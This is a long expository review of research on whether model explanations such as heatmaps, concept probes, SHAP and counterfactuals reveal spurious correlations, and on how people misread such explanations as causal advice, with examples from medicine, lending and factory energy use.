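In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) call a signal spurious if it predicts the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process behind the task. They say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. This meaning differs slightly from "non-causal". For example, a narrowed joint is an effect of arthritis rather than a cause, but a radiologist would not call it spurious. In research on images, a spurious feature is usually one that correlates with the label only because of how the images were collected.

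### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known success began when researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but nobody could interpret it. A less accurate model learned simple rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death.

Rich Caruana (2017) of Microsoft Research explained the pattern in a talk. Doctors consider asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treat them aggressively and often admit them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. As a result, they die less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule was therefore correct about the data, and data on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it.

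Such a model was meant to identify low-risk patients who could recover at home. According to AAAS's conference talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, asthmatics have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. Sending them home would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

The rule revealed an association and gave the researchers reason to suspect that the neural network relied on it too. Medical knowledge explained where the association came from. The association may not be spurious in the causal sense. If asthma leads to faster care and the care saves lives, care is a mediator, and asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia under current practice. The danger came from the decision the researchers wanted the model to support.

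In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) makes the same point about a later, readable model of pneumonia risk. He considers the model correct for insurers, who want to predict costs and deaths under existing care, but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The model had also learned that a history of heart disease or chest pain is associated with lower risk, perhaps for similar reasons.

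People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors would expect. A rule that matched their expectations could have had an equally misleading origin without attracting attention. Caruana pointed out that even if the researchers could remove the asthma problem from the neural network, they wouldn't know which other bad patterns it contained that the rule learner had missed.

### A tag on photographs of horses

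Researchers often call a model that exploits a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recounts that Hans read his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Blocking his view was an intervention that revealed what he relied on.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a similar case in an image classifier. They used heatmaps, a form of feature attribution that scores each pixel of an image and shows the highest scores as bright areas. For many horse photographs, the bright area was on a line of text in the corner rather than on the horse. This text named the source of the photograph and appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection.

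Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it classified a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. The edits established that the classifier relied on the tag. They didn't need a further study to establish that the tag was irrelevant, because people already know that a caption isn't part of a horse.

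Few shortcuts are this easy to recognise. The tag was visible, it stayed in one place, and its irrelevance was obvious.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to examine such models and concluded that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. This was almost inevitable given how researchers had assembled the training data. If the positive images come from one source and the negative ones from another, any feature that distinguishes the sources also predicts the diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives the patient's position and text on the image as examples of such features.

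Here, tests on outside data supported the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that the models seemed accurate on images from the original sources but failed on images from new hospitals.

However, DeGrave and colleagues warn that good performance on outside data would not have shown that the models were free of shortcuts. A shortcut can work in more than one hospital. If hospitals everywhere X-rayed their sickest patients in bed and the others standing up, a model that detected the patient's position would do well in all of them without having learned anything about lungs.

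One can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers, called detectives, that each detect one possible shortcut. If a detective can tell COVID-19 images from other images better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

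A person using a heatmap would have trouble finding the sharpness shortcut, because sharpness is a property of the whole image and there is no particular spot to highlight. The detectors don't have this problem, but they can find only the shortcuts that somebody thought to build a detector for.

### An experiment with planted shortcuts

Successes like these don't show how often explanations work, because researchers can't report shortcuts that nobody noticed. Adebayo and colleagues noted a conflict in the literature. In one famous demonstration, LIME revealed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but several user studies had found that people struggle to use explanations to find such problems. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations worked because the researchers already knew or suspected what was wrong.

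To test this, they planted shortcuts themselves:

1. They took X-rays of hands, which doctors use to assess bone age, X-rays of knees with different grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog.
2. They added a signal to the training images of one class only. The signal was a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For instance, every hand of a child just before puberty might carry the tag "MGH".
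3. They trained neural networks on the altered images. Then they added the signal to clean images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the tagged class.

The researchers counted a network as relying on a signal if more than 85% of its predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals. They therefore knew what a correct explanation should show, which nobody knows for a real dataset.

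They tested three types of explanation. Heatmaps score each pixel by its importance to the prediction. Concept scores measure how much the prediction for a class depends on a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. Influence rankings list the training images that most affected a given prediction.

### What the heatmaps showed

For an image with a planted signal, the ideal heatmap of a network that relies on the signal highlights the signal and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the real heatmaps resembled this ideal, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the simplest method, which scores each pixel by the gradient of the network's output:

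| Images | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, normal network | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

The heatmaps found the tag fairly well and mostly missed the blur. Three other heatmap methods gave the same general picture.

The middle column is more troubling because normal networks hardly responded to the tag, yet their heatmaps highlighted it almost as much as the flawed networks' heatmaps did, and slightly more for dogs. Someone who saw the tag highlighted on a picture of a dog would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. This false alarm is worse than the one suppressors cause, because a model at least uses a suppressor.

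Guided backpropagation, a method that changes how the gradient passes through the network, found the tag best, with similarities of 0.76 to 0.88. It also gave the most false alarms, with similarities of 0.61 to 0.81 for normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this family can produce the same heatmap even when the network's later layers change, so a bright tag may reflect the picture more than the network.

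They also considered a user who sees only clean images because she doesn't know about the signal. They compared the heatmaps of flawed and normal networks on the same clean images. Similar heatmaps would give her no reason to worry. Guided backpropagation gave fairly similar heatmaps, with a similarity score of 0.75 for hands, while the other methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39. These low scores don't show that the shortcut caused the difference, because two normal networks from separate training runs may also produce different heatmaps. Even if the shortcut did cause it, a heatmap of an image without the tag can't highlight the tag.

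This scenario is somewhat pessimistic. About one in five of Lapuschkin's horse photographs had the tag, so anyone who browsed enough heatmaps would have come across it. A user is more likely to miss the signal entirely if it is rare or hard to see.

### Concepts and influential examples

The concept scores did better when Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as a concept. The scores showed which networks relied on them, without false alarms for normal networks. Blur remained hard to detect even when they tested for it. But a user has to think of the concept first, because the scores of flawed and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable when only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, were tested.

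Influence rankings had the same limitation. When the test image had a tag, the ranking for a flawed network contained more tagged training images, so a user who chose such an image and knew what to look for could spot the pattern.

A common check on these rankings made the flawed networks look more trustworthy. It measures the share of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the test image, on the theory that a network that has learned sensible features will rely on similar cases. The planted signal raised this share.

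### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants judged classifiers of dog breeds and said how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the others. The table gives the median answers:

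| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were given both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who didn't know about the spurious signal.

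The medians support a slightly milder conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the flawed one a 3, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have made people a little more hesitant about the flawed model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that relied on reviewers with this much doubt might well use the model anyway.

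Other evidence also suggests that heatmaps help people less than one might hope. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which heatmaps of images were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. They also mention an experiment in which Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text and found that how well an attribution method worked depended on the task and the shortcut. Results from images may therefore not carry over to other kinds of data.

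### Evidence that people can't see

An explanation might contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to notice. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing the human with a classifier. The tests used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes and three artificial signals: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

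For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind had produced an explanation, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

On one dataset, the classifier was about 99% to 100% accurate with heatmaps. It was at least 98% accurate even on images that contained no signal and belonged to a class unrelated to the signal, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would help a person. On the other dataset, it was 72% to 83% accurate with heatmaps and did better with influential training images, at 80% to 89%.

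Cardozo and colleagues also object to the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. They created one set of ideal heatmaps and another of random noise. On the measure for a known signal, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, although the noise contains no information about the network. Comparing scores for similar images, as in the table of tags above, is therefore safer than relying on any single score.

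The study shows that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut, but it's less clear that anyone could use it. The classifier was trained on 140 networks, and the researchers already knew which ones were flawed. An engineer who had such a collection for her own shortcut would already know what the shortcut was. The classifier's high accuracy on unrelated images also suggests that it may not have detected the shortcut itself, since networks trained on altered images may differ from the others in many small ways that reveal their training data. To be useful in practice, the classifier would have to recognise networks with shortcuts that were absent from its training data.

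### From a suspicious pattern to a test

More recent work tries to automate the search for spurious correlations. *UNMASK* describes a system for text classifiers that distinguishes whether a feature is associated with a label in the data from whether the model relies on that feature. Its main test case is deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, "never" is more common in contradictions, but a model that has learned to understand the sentences might not need this clue.

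The system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The code runs on the data. The system keeps a pattern if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. The system looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it will still choose the associated label too often.
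4. A language model rewrites some texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the system concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

Ten patterns passed the test of association. The edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor, relied on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, yet neither classifier relied on it. An explanation of the data would have been the same for both classifiers and would have ranked this pattern near the top.

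The researchers then retrained the classifiers to depend less on the confirmed patterns. With the best method, BERT's accuracy rose from about 52% to 65% on a separate test set of sentence pairs where such shortcuts lead to errors. Because the association no longer holds in this test set, the improvement supports the judgement that the patterns were unreliable guides to meaning.

In a control experiment on film reviews, the system found many words that were strongly associated with positive or negative labels. It had enough examples to test 5 of these words in one dataset and 8 in another, and found that the classifier relied on none of them. The researchers had expected this, since words of praise are part of what makes a review positive. However, the edits kept each review's sentiment, so they left other words of praise or criticism in place. The test therefore shows only that the classifier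 didn't depend on a particular word when the rest of the review expressed the same sentiment, not that it ignored such words.

This system relies on its instructions to judge whether a pattern is spurious. The first language model looks for patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task, and the second judges whether an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Both steps require an understanding of the task, which the association between patterns and labels can't provide. In an audit of 100 edits that the system had accepted, 94 preserved the correct answer.

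The same researchers also searched a dataset of people's preferences between AI systems' answers, without testing any model. In the safety part of the dataset, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly, and they list this as a spurious correlation. But when a request is dangerous, refusing may be what makes an answer better, so a strong association doesn't show whether a system trained on these data would learn a shortcut or the right lesson.

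The system also can't find a shortcut that nobody can write as simple code, such as a topic or a writing style. An edit that removes one pattern may change other things too, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what the pattern itself contributes.

### When a concept is not what its name suggests

Concept scores were the only explanations that led people to reject the flawed model, but they depend on a step that can itself pick up spurious correlations. To specify a concept such as "horse", a user collects images with and without horses. A linear classifier, called a probe, then learns to use the network's internal activations to distinguish the two groups. People usually trust the probe if it recognises the concept in new images.

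*Probing the Probes* reports an experiment that undermines this trust. The researchers trained a horse probe in the usual way and collected 50 images without horses in which it wrongly detected one. They then trained a second probe to separate these images from ordinary images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse. They repeated this for 148 concepts. On new images, the second probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing.

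The second probes must have learned things that tend to accompany the concept, which for horses might be fields and fences. The normal probes seem to have learned many of the same things. The directions that the two kinds of probe found in the network's activations had an average similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two things that often occur together, had a similarity of 0.44.

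The researchers chose the 50 images because the first probe responded to them, so some similarity was inevitable. The 74% accuracy is harder to dismiss, because it comes from images where the task was to find the real concept. Each probe also had only 100 training images, and more might have helped it distinguish horses from fields.

This gives someone looking for shortcuts a second way to go wrong. If most of the example images for "hospital tag" come from one hospital, the probe may learn to detect that hospital's scanner instead of the tag. A high concept score would then lead the user to blame the tag, and she might crop it out of every image without solving the problem.

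Sparse autoencoders, a newer method mostly applied to language models, don't require the user to name the concept in advance. They translate a network's activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers then name a feature based on the texts that activate it. This could help find shortcuts nobody has thought of, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) reviews evidence that the names may not hold up outside the data used to find the features. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found using chat-formatted text, failed to generalise when the same model read ordinary web text.

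Lee and colleagues give an invented example that shows why this can happen. A translation model has to choose between masculine and feminine words, and in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. It might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case it isn't. The training data can't distinguish these two explanations because they contain no sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse.

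The problem of undetermined causes also arises inside the network. Intervening on the neuron does change the translation, but the data don't determine what the neuron stands for. Lee and colleagues mention some successes, including one in which researchers improved a model's performance on programming tasks by strengthening features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The researchers didn't have to rely on the features' names alone, because they could check whether the programs got better.

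### What an engineer would need

Adebayo and colleagues begin their paper with an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. The evidence suggests what would give her a reasonable chance of finding out.

According to Adebayo and colleagues, she should compute a heatmap for an image that contains the tag and for the class that the tag goes with. If the tag marks severe arthritis, a heatmap for "healthy" may not reveal it. Since she doesn't know which images or classes matter, she should look at many images from every class, and preferably from every source.

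She also has to recognise the problem when she sees it. This is easier with a tag, which has a name and a location, than with blur or contrast. And she has to find it implausible that a tag could be a sign of arthritis. Implausible features are easy to spot in X-rays but much harder to spot in a table of customer data. In the renewal simulation, one of the most misleading features was the size of a customer's discount. A manager looking for implausible features would miss this spurious correlation even if discount size were at the top of the list, because discounts would be expected to affect renewals.

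If the heatmap highlights the tag, she needs another network's heatmap to compare it with, because the heatmaps of normal networks highlighted tags too. She could train a second network on images with the tags cropped out, show it tagged images, and see whether its heatmaps differ.

She would do better to test the network directly, by covering the tag with ordinary background and recording how the predictions change. Covering any part of an image may change the predictions, so she should also cover an equally large patch elsewhere and compare the effects. She can then paste the tag onto images of healthy knees. If the network predicts arthritis in most of them, it relies on the tag, whatever the heatmaps look like.

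Data from another hospital would also help, if that hospital stamps its images differently. The rule based only on the clinic's stamp is right 84% of the time. It would be right only 30% of the time in a hospital that puts the same stamp on every X-ray and where 30% of patients have arthritis. But if the other hospital also had a specialist clinic that stamped its images, the rule could look as accurate as before.

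None of this would reveal a shortcut that she hasn't thought of and can't see. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. No single part of an X-ray shows the scanner type, so she couldn't cover it up or paste it onto another image. If the hospital recorded which scanner it used, she could still check whether the network can tell fractured hips from healthy ones among images from the same type of scanner.

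## How people read and act on explanations as if they were causal

Someone who finds nothing suspicious in an explanation may act on it. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that its system would have granted the loan if her income had been higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. It describes the system, but people also use sentences of this form to talk about causes.

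Psychologists have used stories to study how thinking about alternatives affects people's judgments about causes. In one story, a runner loses a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue. People blame the painkiller more if she could have taken another one without that side effect than if the alternative would have tired her too. They seem to judge causes partly by imagining what would have happened otherwise, and a counterfactual explanation gives them an alternative to imagine.

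### Office plants and salaries

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether such explanations change what people believe about the world. They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and assigned them at random to three groups:

- 30 people heard nothing about AI.
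- 31 people learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- 32 people learned the same and also received a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors. One began, "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted", and ended with a salary of at least £30,000.

Some of the nine factors plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Some look irrelevant, such as an office plant or a smart watch. Others look like effects of a high salary, such as expensive clothes or a penthouse apartment. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would expect people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom to increase his salary. The first question is about association and the second about causation.

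People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend the factors than people in either other group. Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed causal beliefs without changing beliefs about how well the factors predict salary.

The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers, and Tešić and Hahn say that the experiment had too few participants. They found no significant effect for the degree or for working in the public or private sector, perhaps because people already thought that these affect salaries. The same researchers repeated the comparison in a larger experiment with 271 people, and the explanations again raised recommendations but not expectations. This experiment used the same materials, so it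 provides no evidence about loans or medicine. Tešić and Hahn expect a larger effect in unfamiliar domains, where people have weaker prior beliefs.

It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from the explanations being counterfactual. The group with explanations learned that each factor could reverse the prediction by itself, while the group that saw only the prediction learned that the system used several factors but not how much each one mattered. A feature attribution that gave people the same information might have changed their recommendations just as much.

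### SHAP and LIME in business research

Researchers make similar inferences in published papers. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They judged that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanation and that another 15% were worded ambiguously. Such conclusions were no less common in leading journals, which published 73% of the sample and 76% of the papers that drew them.

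The 42% may include papers whose conclusions about the data are correct, even though the method doesn't justify them. It also includes papers that made no causal claims and only ranked features by importance. Others wrote that increasing the top features would increase the outcome, or advised policymakers to act on them.

Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications to see how often such conclusions would be right. A linear formula with ten features and some noise determined who got a loan, so they knew each feature's marginal effect, or how much the outcome changes with that feature. They trained a neural network to predict approval, used SHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for 100 applicants, and checked whether the features' scores had the same signs and order as their marginal effects. SHAP did no better than random numbers on either test. LIME did better but was far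 from perfect.

In one example, a loan applicant named John had no late payments in the past two years, so SHAP gave the late-payments feature his largest positive score. Someone who took a positive score to mean a positive effect would wrongly conclude that paying late helps people get loans.

The score is reasonable, because John's record is better than average and made the model's prediction more favorable to him. But as in the LendingClub test, a SHAP value in a linear model is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Its sign therefore differs from the coefficient's for everyone with a below-average value, often about half of all applicants. SHAP would fail this test even with a perfect model, so the test mainly shows that people shouldn't read SHAP values as slopes.

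Ragodos and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each SHAP value by the distance from the average. The correction raised the correlation between the estimated and true order of the features from near 0 to about 0.6. They used the corrected values in their further tests.

### Accuracy and correlated features

One of these tests compared three networks trained for different lengths of time. Given one approved and one rejected applicant, they ranked the approved one higher 60%, 93% and 99% of the time. The explanations matched the marginal effects better as accuracy rose, but even the best network's explanations got the signs of some effects wrong. Many functions can predict almost equally well, and a network may learn one that weights the features differently from the true formula.

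SHAP and LIME matched the true effects less well when features were correlated. In the original simulation, married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner, and both marriage and a cosigner raised the chance of approval. The two methods almost never gave marriage the right sign. When Ragodos and colleagues made the features independent, both methods did better, and LIME became good at finding the three most important features.

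These are mostly errors about association, and better models or better use of the software can reduce them. But the tests with correlated features also have a causal problem. In the simulation, late payments lower an applicant's credit score, and Ragodos and colleagues count that indirect influence in the marginal effect of late payments. Even a perfect model could assign much of this influence to the credit score, which is a mediator.

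Ragodos and colleagues note that marginal effects don't show causation in real data without further assumptions. A researcher could therefore correct every error they describe and still be wrong about what to change. In the renewal simulation, for instance, customers who reported more bugs did renew more often, although reporting bugs had no effect on renewal.

### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

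Algorithmic recourse is advice to people on how to reverse an unfavourable decision by an automated system. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish between acceptance, where following the advice changes the system's decision, and improvement, where it changes the person's real condition, such as a borrower's ability to repay.

Their main example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid. With invented numbers, suppose that 20% of unvaccinated visitors and 5% of vaccinated ones are infected, and that vaccination is the reason for the difference. Of the infected, 80% cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. The best predictor of infection then gives these risks:

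| | Cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | 67% | 5% |
| Vaccinated | 30% | 1% |

The hospital admits visitors with a predicted risk below 10%. It turns away an unvaccinated woman with a cough, and the system's explanation is that the hospital would have admitted her if she hadn't been coughing. She takes cough drops, the cough stops, and her predicted risk falls from 67% to 5%. The hospital lets her in, but she is as likely to be infected as before.

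If all visitors took cough drops, the system would assign a 5% risk to every unvaccinated visitor, although 20% of them would be infected. The hospital might notice and retrain the model. Since nobody would be coughing, the new model would assign a 20% risk to the unvaccinated and 5% to the vaccinated, so cough drops would no longer get an unvaccinated visitor in.

Vaccination would not cure the woman's current infection, but it would lower her risk of infection at a later visit from 20% to 5%. The model would also remain accurate. About 13.5% of vaccinated visitors cough and get a prediction of 30%, and the rest get 1%, so the average prediction matches the true rate of 5%. König and colleagues prove that the best predictor stays accurate in this way when people change only causes of the outcome, provided there are no hidden common causes and the changed cases resemble ones in the original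 data.

The hospital could instead remove coughing from the model, but it would lose useful information. König's doctoral thesis, *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2023), draws the same distinction between diagnosis, which can use symptoms, and treatment, which has to act on causes.

### Recourse that aims at improvement

König and colleagues keep the model and change the advice. Their method looks for the cheapest action a after which a person with features x has a sufficiently high chance of a good outcome:

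P(Y = 1 after the action | x, do(a)) ≥ γ.

Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as not being infected, and γ is a chosen level of confidence. The most precise version of the method needs a full structural causal model. Another version needs only the causal graph and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes, but it gives the average chance of the good outcome for a group of similar people instead of the chance for an individual.

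If the model remains accurate after the action, improvement also makes acceptance likely. The average predicted chance of a good outcome is then γ. Suppose the system accepts people whose prediction is above t, and let η be the share that it accepts. Predictions can't exceed 1 for those it accepts or t for the others, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging this gives

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the system will accept at least 90%.

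König and colleagues compared their method with counterfactual explanations and with causal recourse, an earlier method that accounts for how features affect one another but still aims only to change the prediction. The table shows two of their simulations, in which both recourse methods had a target of 95%. In one, an employer predicts whether applicants are skilled programmers. The other is a more detailed version of the Covid example.

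| Simulation | Advice from | Accepted | Improved | Accepted by a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| Programming | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| Programming | Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Covid | Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Covid | Improvement-focused recourse | 95% | 95% | 95% |

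With the first two methods, the advice to programmers was to tune their profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for example by adding more entries. With improvement-focused recourse, it was to get a degree or gain experience. Following that advice took about a hundred times as much effort as following the advice from causal recourse, on a scale the researchers set themselves.

König and colleagues argue that advice that only changes the prediction is unlikely to work once the model is retrained. The table supports this weakly for programmers and not at all for Covid. But König and colleagues retrained the models on the original data, which included nobody who had followed the advice. In the cough-drop example, the advice stops working because the new data include such people.

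Restricting the advice to causes doesn't guarantee improvement either. In a simulation where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse got everyone accepted, but only 49% improved, because it moved people just past the acceptance threshold of 0.5, where the chance of a good outcome is about even.

The simulations used the true causal model, which a bank or hospital would not have. Improvement-focused recourse is also unsuited to someone who wants to contest a decision. König and colleagues imagine an event that turns a man away because a model associates his country of origin with Covid. He can't change his country of origin, but he could challenge the decision if he were told that a different one would have lowered his predicted risk.

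### Staff numbers as a stand-in for batch size

Managers use models to ask what would happen if they changed something. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) describes a simulated factory where the goal is to reduce energy consumption. Larger batches need more workers and also affect energy use, but the number of workers has no effect on it.

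In a simpler, hypothetical factory, each unit in a batch takes 10 kilowatt-hours, and one worker is assigned for every 10 units. The rule "100 kilowatt-hours per worker" then predicts energy use perfectly. A manager who read the rule as causal might cut the staff on a 500-unit batch from 50 to 30, expecting to save 2,000 kilowatt-hours, but she would save nothing. If she instead used the rule to estimate the saving from cutting the batch to 300 units, and left the staff figure at 50, it would predict no saving, although the true saving would be 2,000 kilowatt-hours.

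Zapata Gonzalez trained six kinds of model on 8,000 batches, once with all the variables as inputs and once according to the causal graph, where each variable depends only on its direct causes. The models then predicted energy use for 8,000 new batches, and for a what-if question in which every batch has 300 units. The table gives the total error as a percentage of total energy use:

| Model | All inputs, new batches | All inputs, what-if | Causal graph, new batches | Causal graph, what-if |
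|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.7% | 42.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Linear regression | 0.7% | 41.5% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Additive model | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Neural network | 2.0% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 0.6% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 8.7% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| XGBoost | 3.4% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

For the models given all inputs, good test scores did not show that their what-if answers were right. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, predicted new batches almost perfectly. But its formula used only productivity and the number of workers, so changing the batch size did not change the prediction. A manager could read the whole formula and still be misled. When given the causal graph, symbolic regression recovered nearly all the terms of the true equations.

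However, the comparison changes two things at once. The causal models leave staff out of the energy equation and update everything that batch size affects. For the other models, Zapata Gonzalez changed only the batch size, which created 300-unit batches with the staff of much larger or smaller ones. Those models might have answered well if Zapata Gonzalez had updated the staff numbers too. But updating would not help a manager who asks about cutting staff, because a model that relies on staff numbers will predict a saving that doesn't exist.

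A second test on four benchmark datasets was less encouraging. Training on the causal graph reduced the what-if error by six to nine percentage points, but the best model's error was still 104%, worse than the 100% from guessing zero for every case. Even with the right graph, a model may learn the equations too poorly to answer questions about interventions.

### Warnings, wording and causal graphs

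A warning is the possible remedy with the most direct evidence. In their larger experiment, Tešić and Hahn gave half the participants a note. For people who received explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors need not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were also about correlations. These people were less willing to recommend the factors than people who read the same explanations without a note. Their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only a prediction.

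This is one experiment with about 45 people per group. Participants saw the note again just before they answered, so the result doesn't show whether the note would still work a week later or would stop someone from spending money on a useless change. Some may also have given their answer because the note seemed to suggest it.

A general warning may also discourage people from changes that would help, because it can make them doubt every feature. Recommendations appeared to be lower for almost all the factors, and the note gave people no way to tell a plausible cause, such as a degree, from an implausible one, such as an office plant.

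Careful wording alone seems unlikely to be enough. People in the experiment read that the AI system would have *predicted* a higher salary, not that Tom would have earned one, and they still became more willing to recommend the factors. Tešić and Hahn didn't compare this wording with others, so a clearer one might work better. The hospital could say that stopping the cough would change its estimate but not the infection, though whoever writes that has to know that the cough is a symptom.

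In research papers, wording matters because it determines whether a claim is true. In the loan simulation, "Late payments have a positive effect on approval" is false, but "John's lack of late payments raised his predicted chance" is true.

Of the ways to prevent misreading, showing people the assumed causal graph has the least evidence. Zapata Gonzalez used the graph to train the models but did not test whether people understood it or made better decisions with it. Showing the graph could still help, because a production manager who sees an arrow from staff to energy can object that the factory hires more people for larger batches. But a reader without such knowledge may accept a wrong graph as readily as a wrong explanation. Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that in practice nobody can confirm that a graph is exactly right, but did not test what happens when it is wrong.

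Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means. They cite a study of restaurant survival in which Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find important features, then estimated those features' effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. Such estimates depend on assumptions about confounding. The factory could largely avoid those assumptions by choosing some batches at random, making them with 300 units, and reading the meter.
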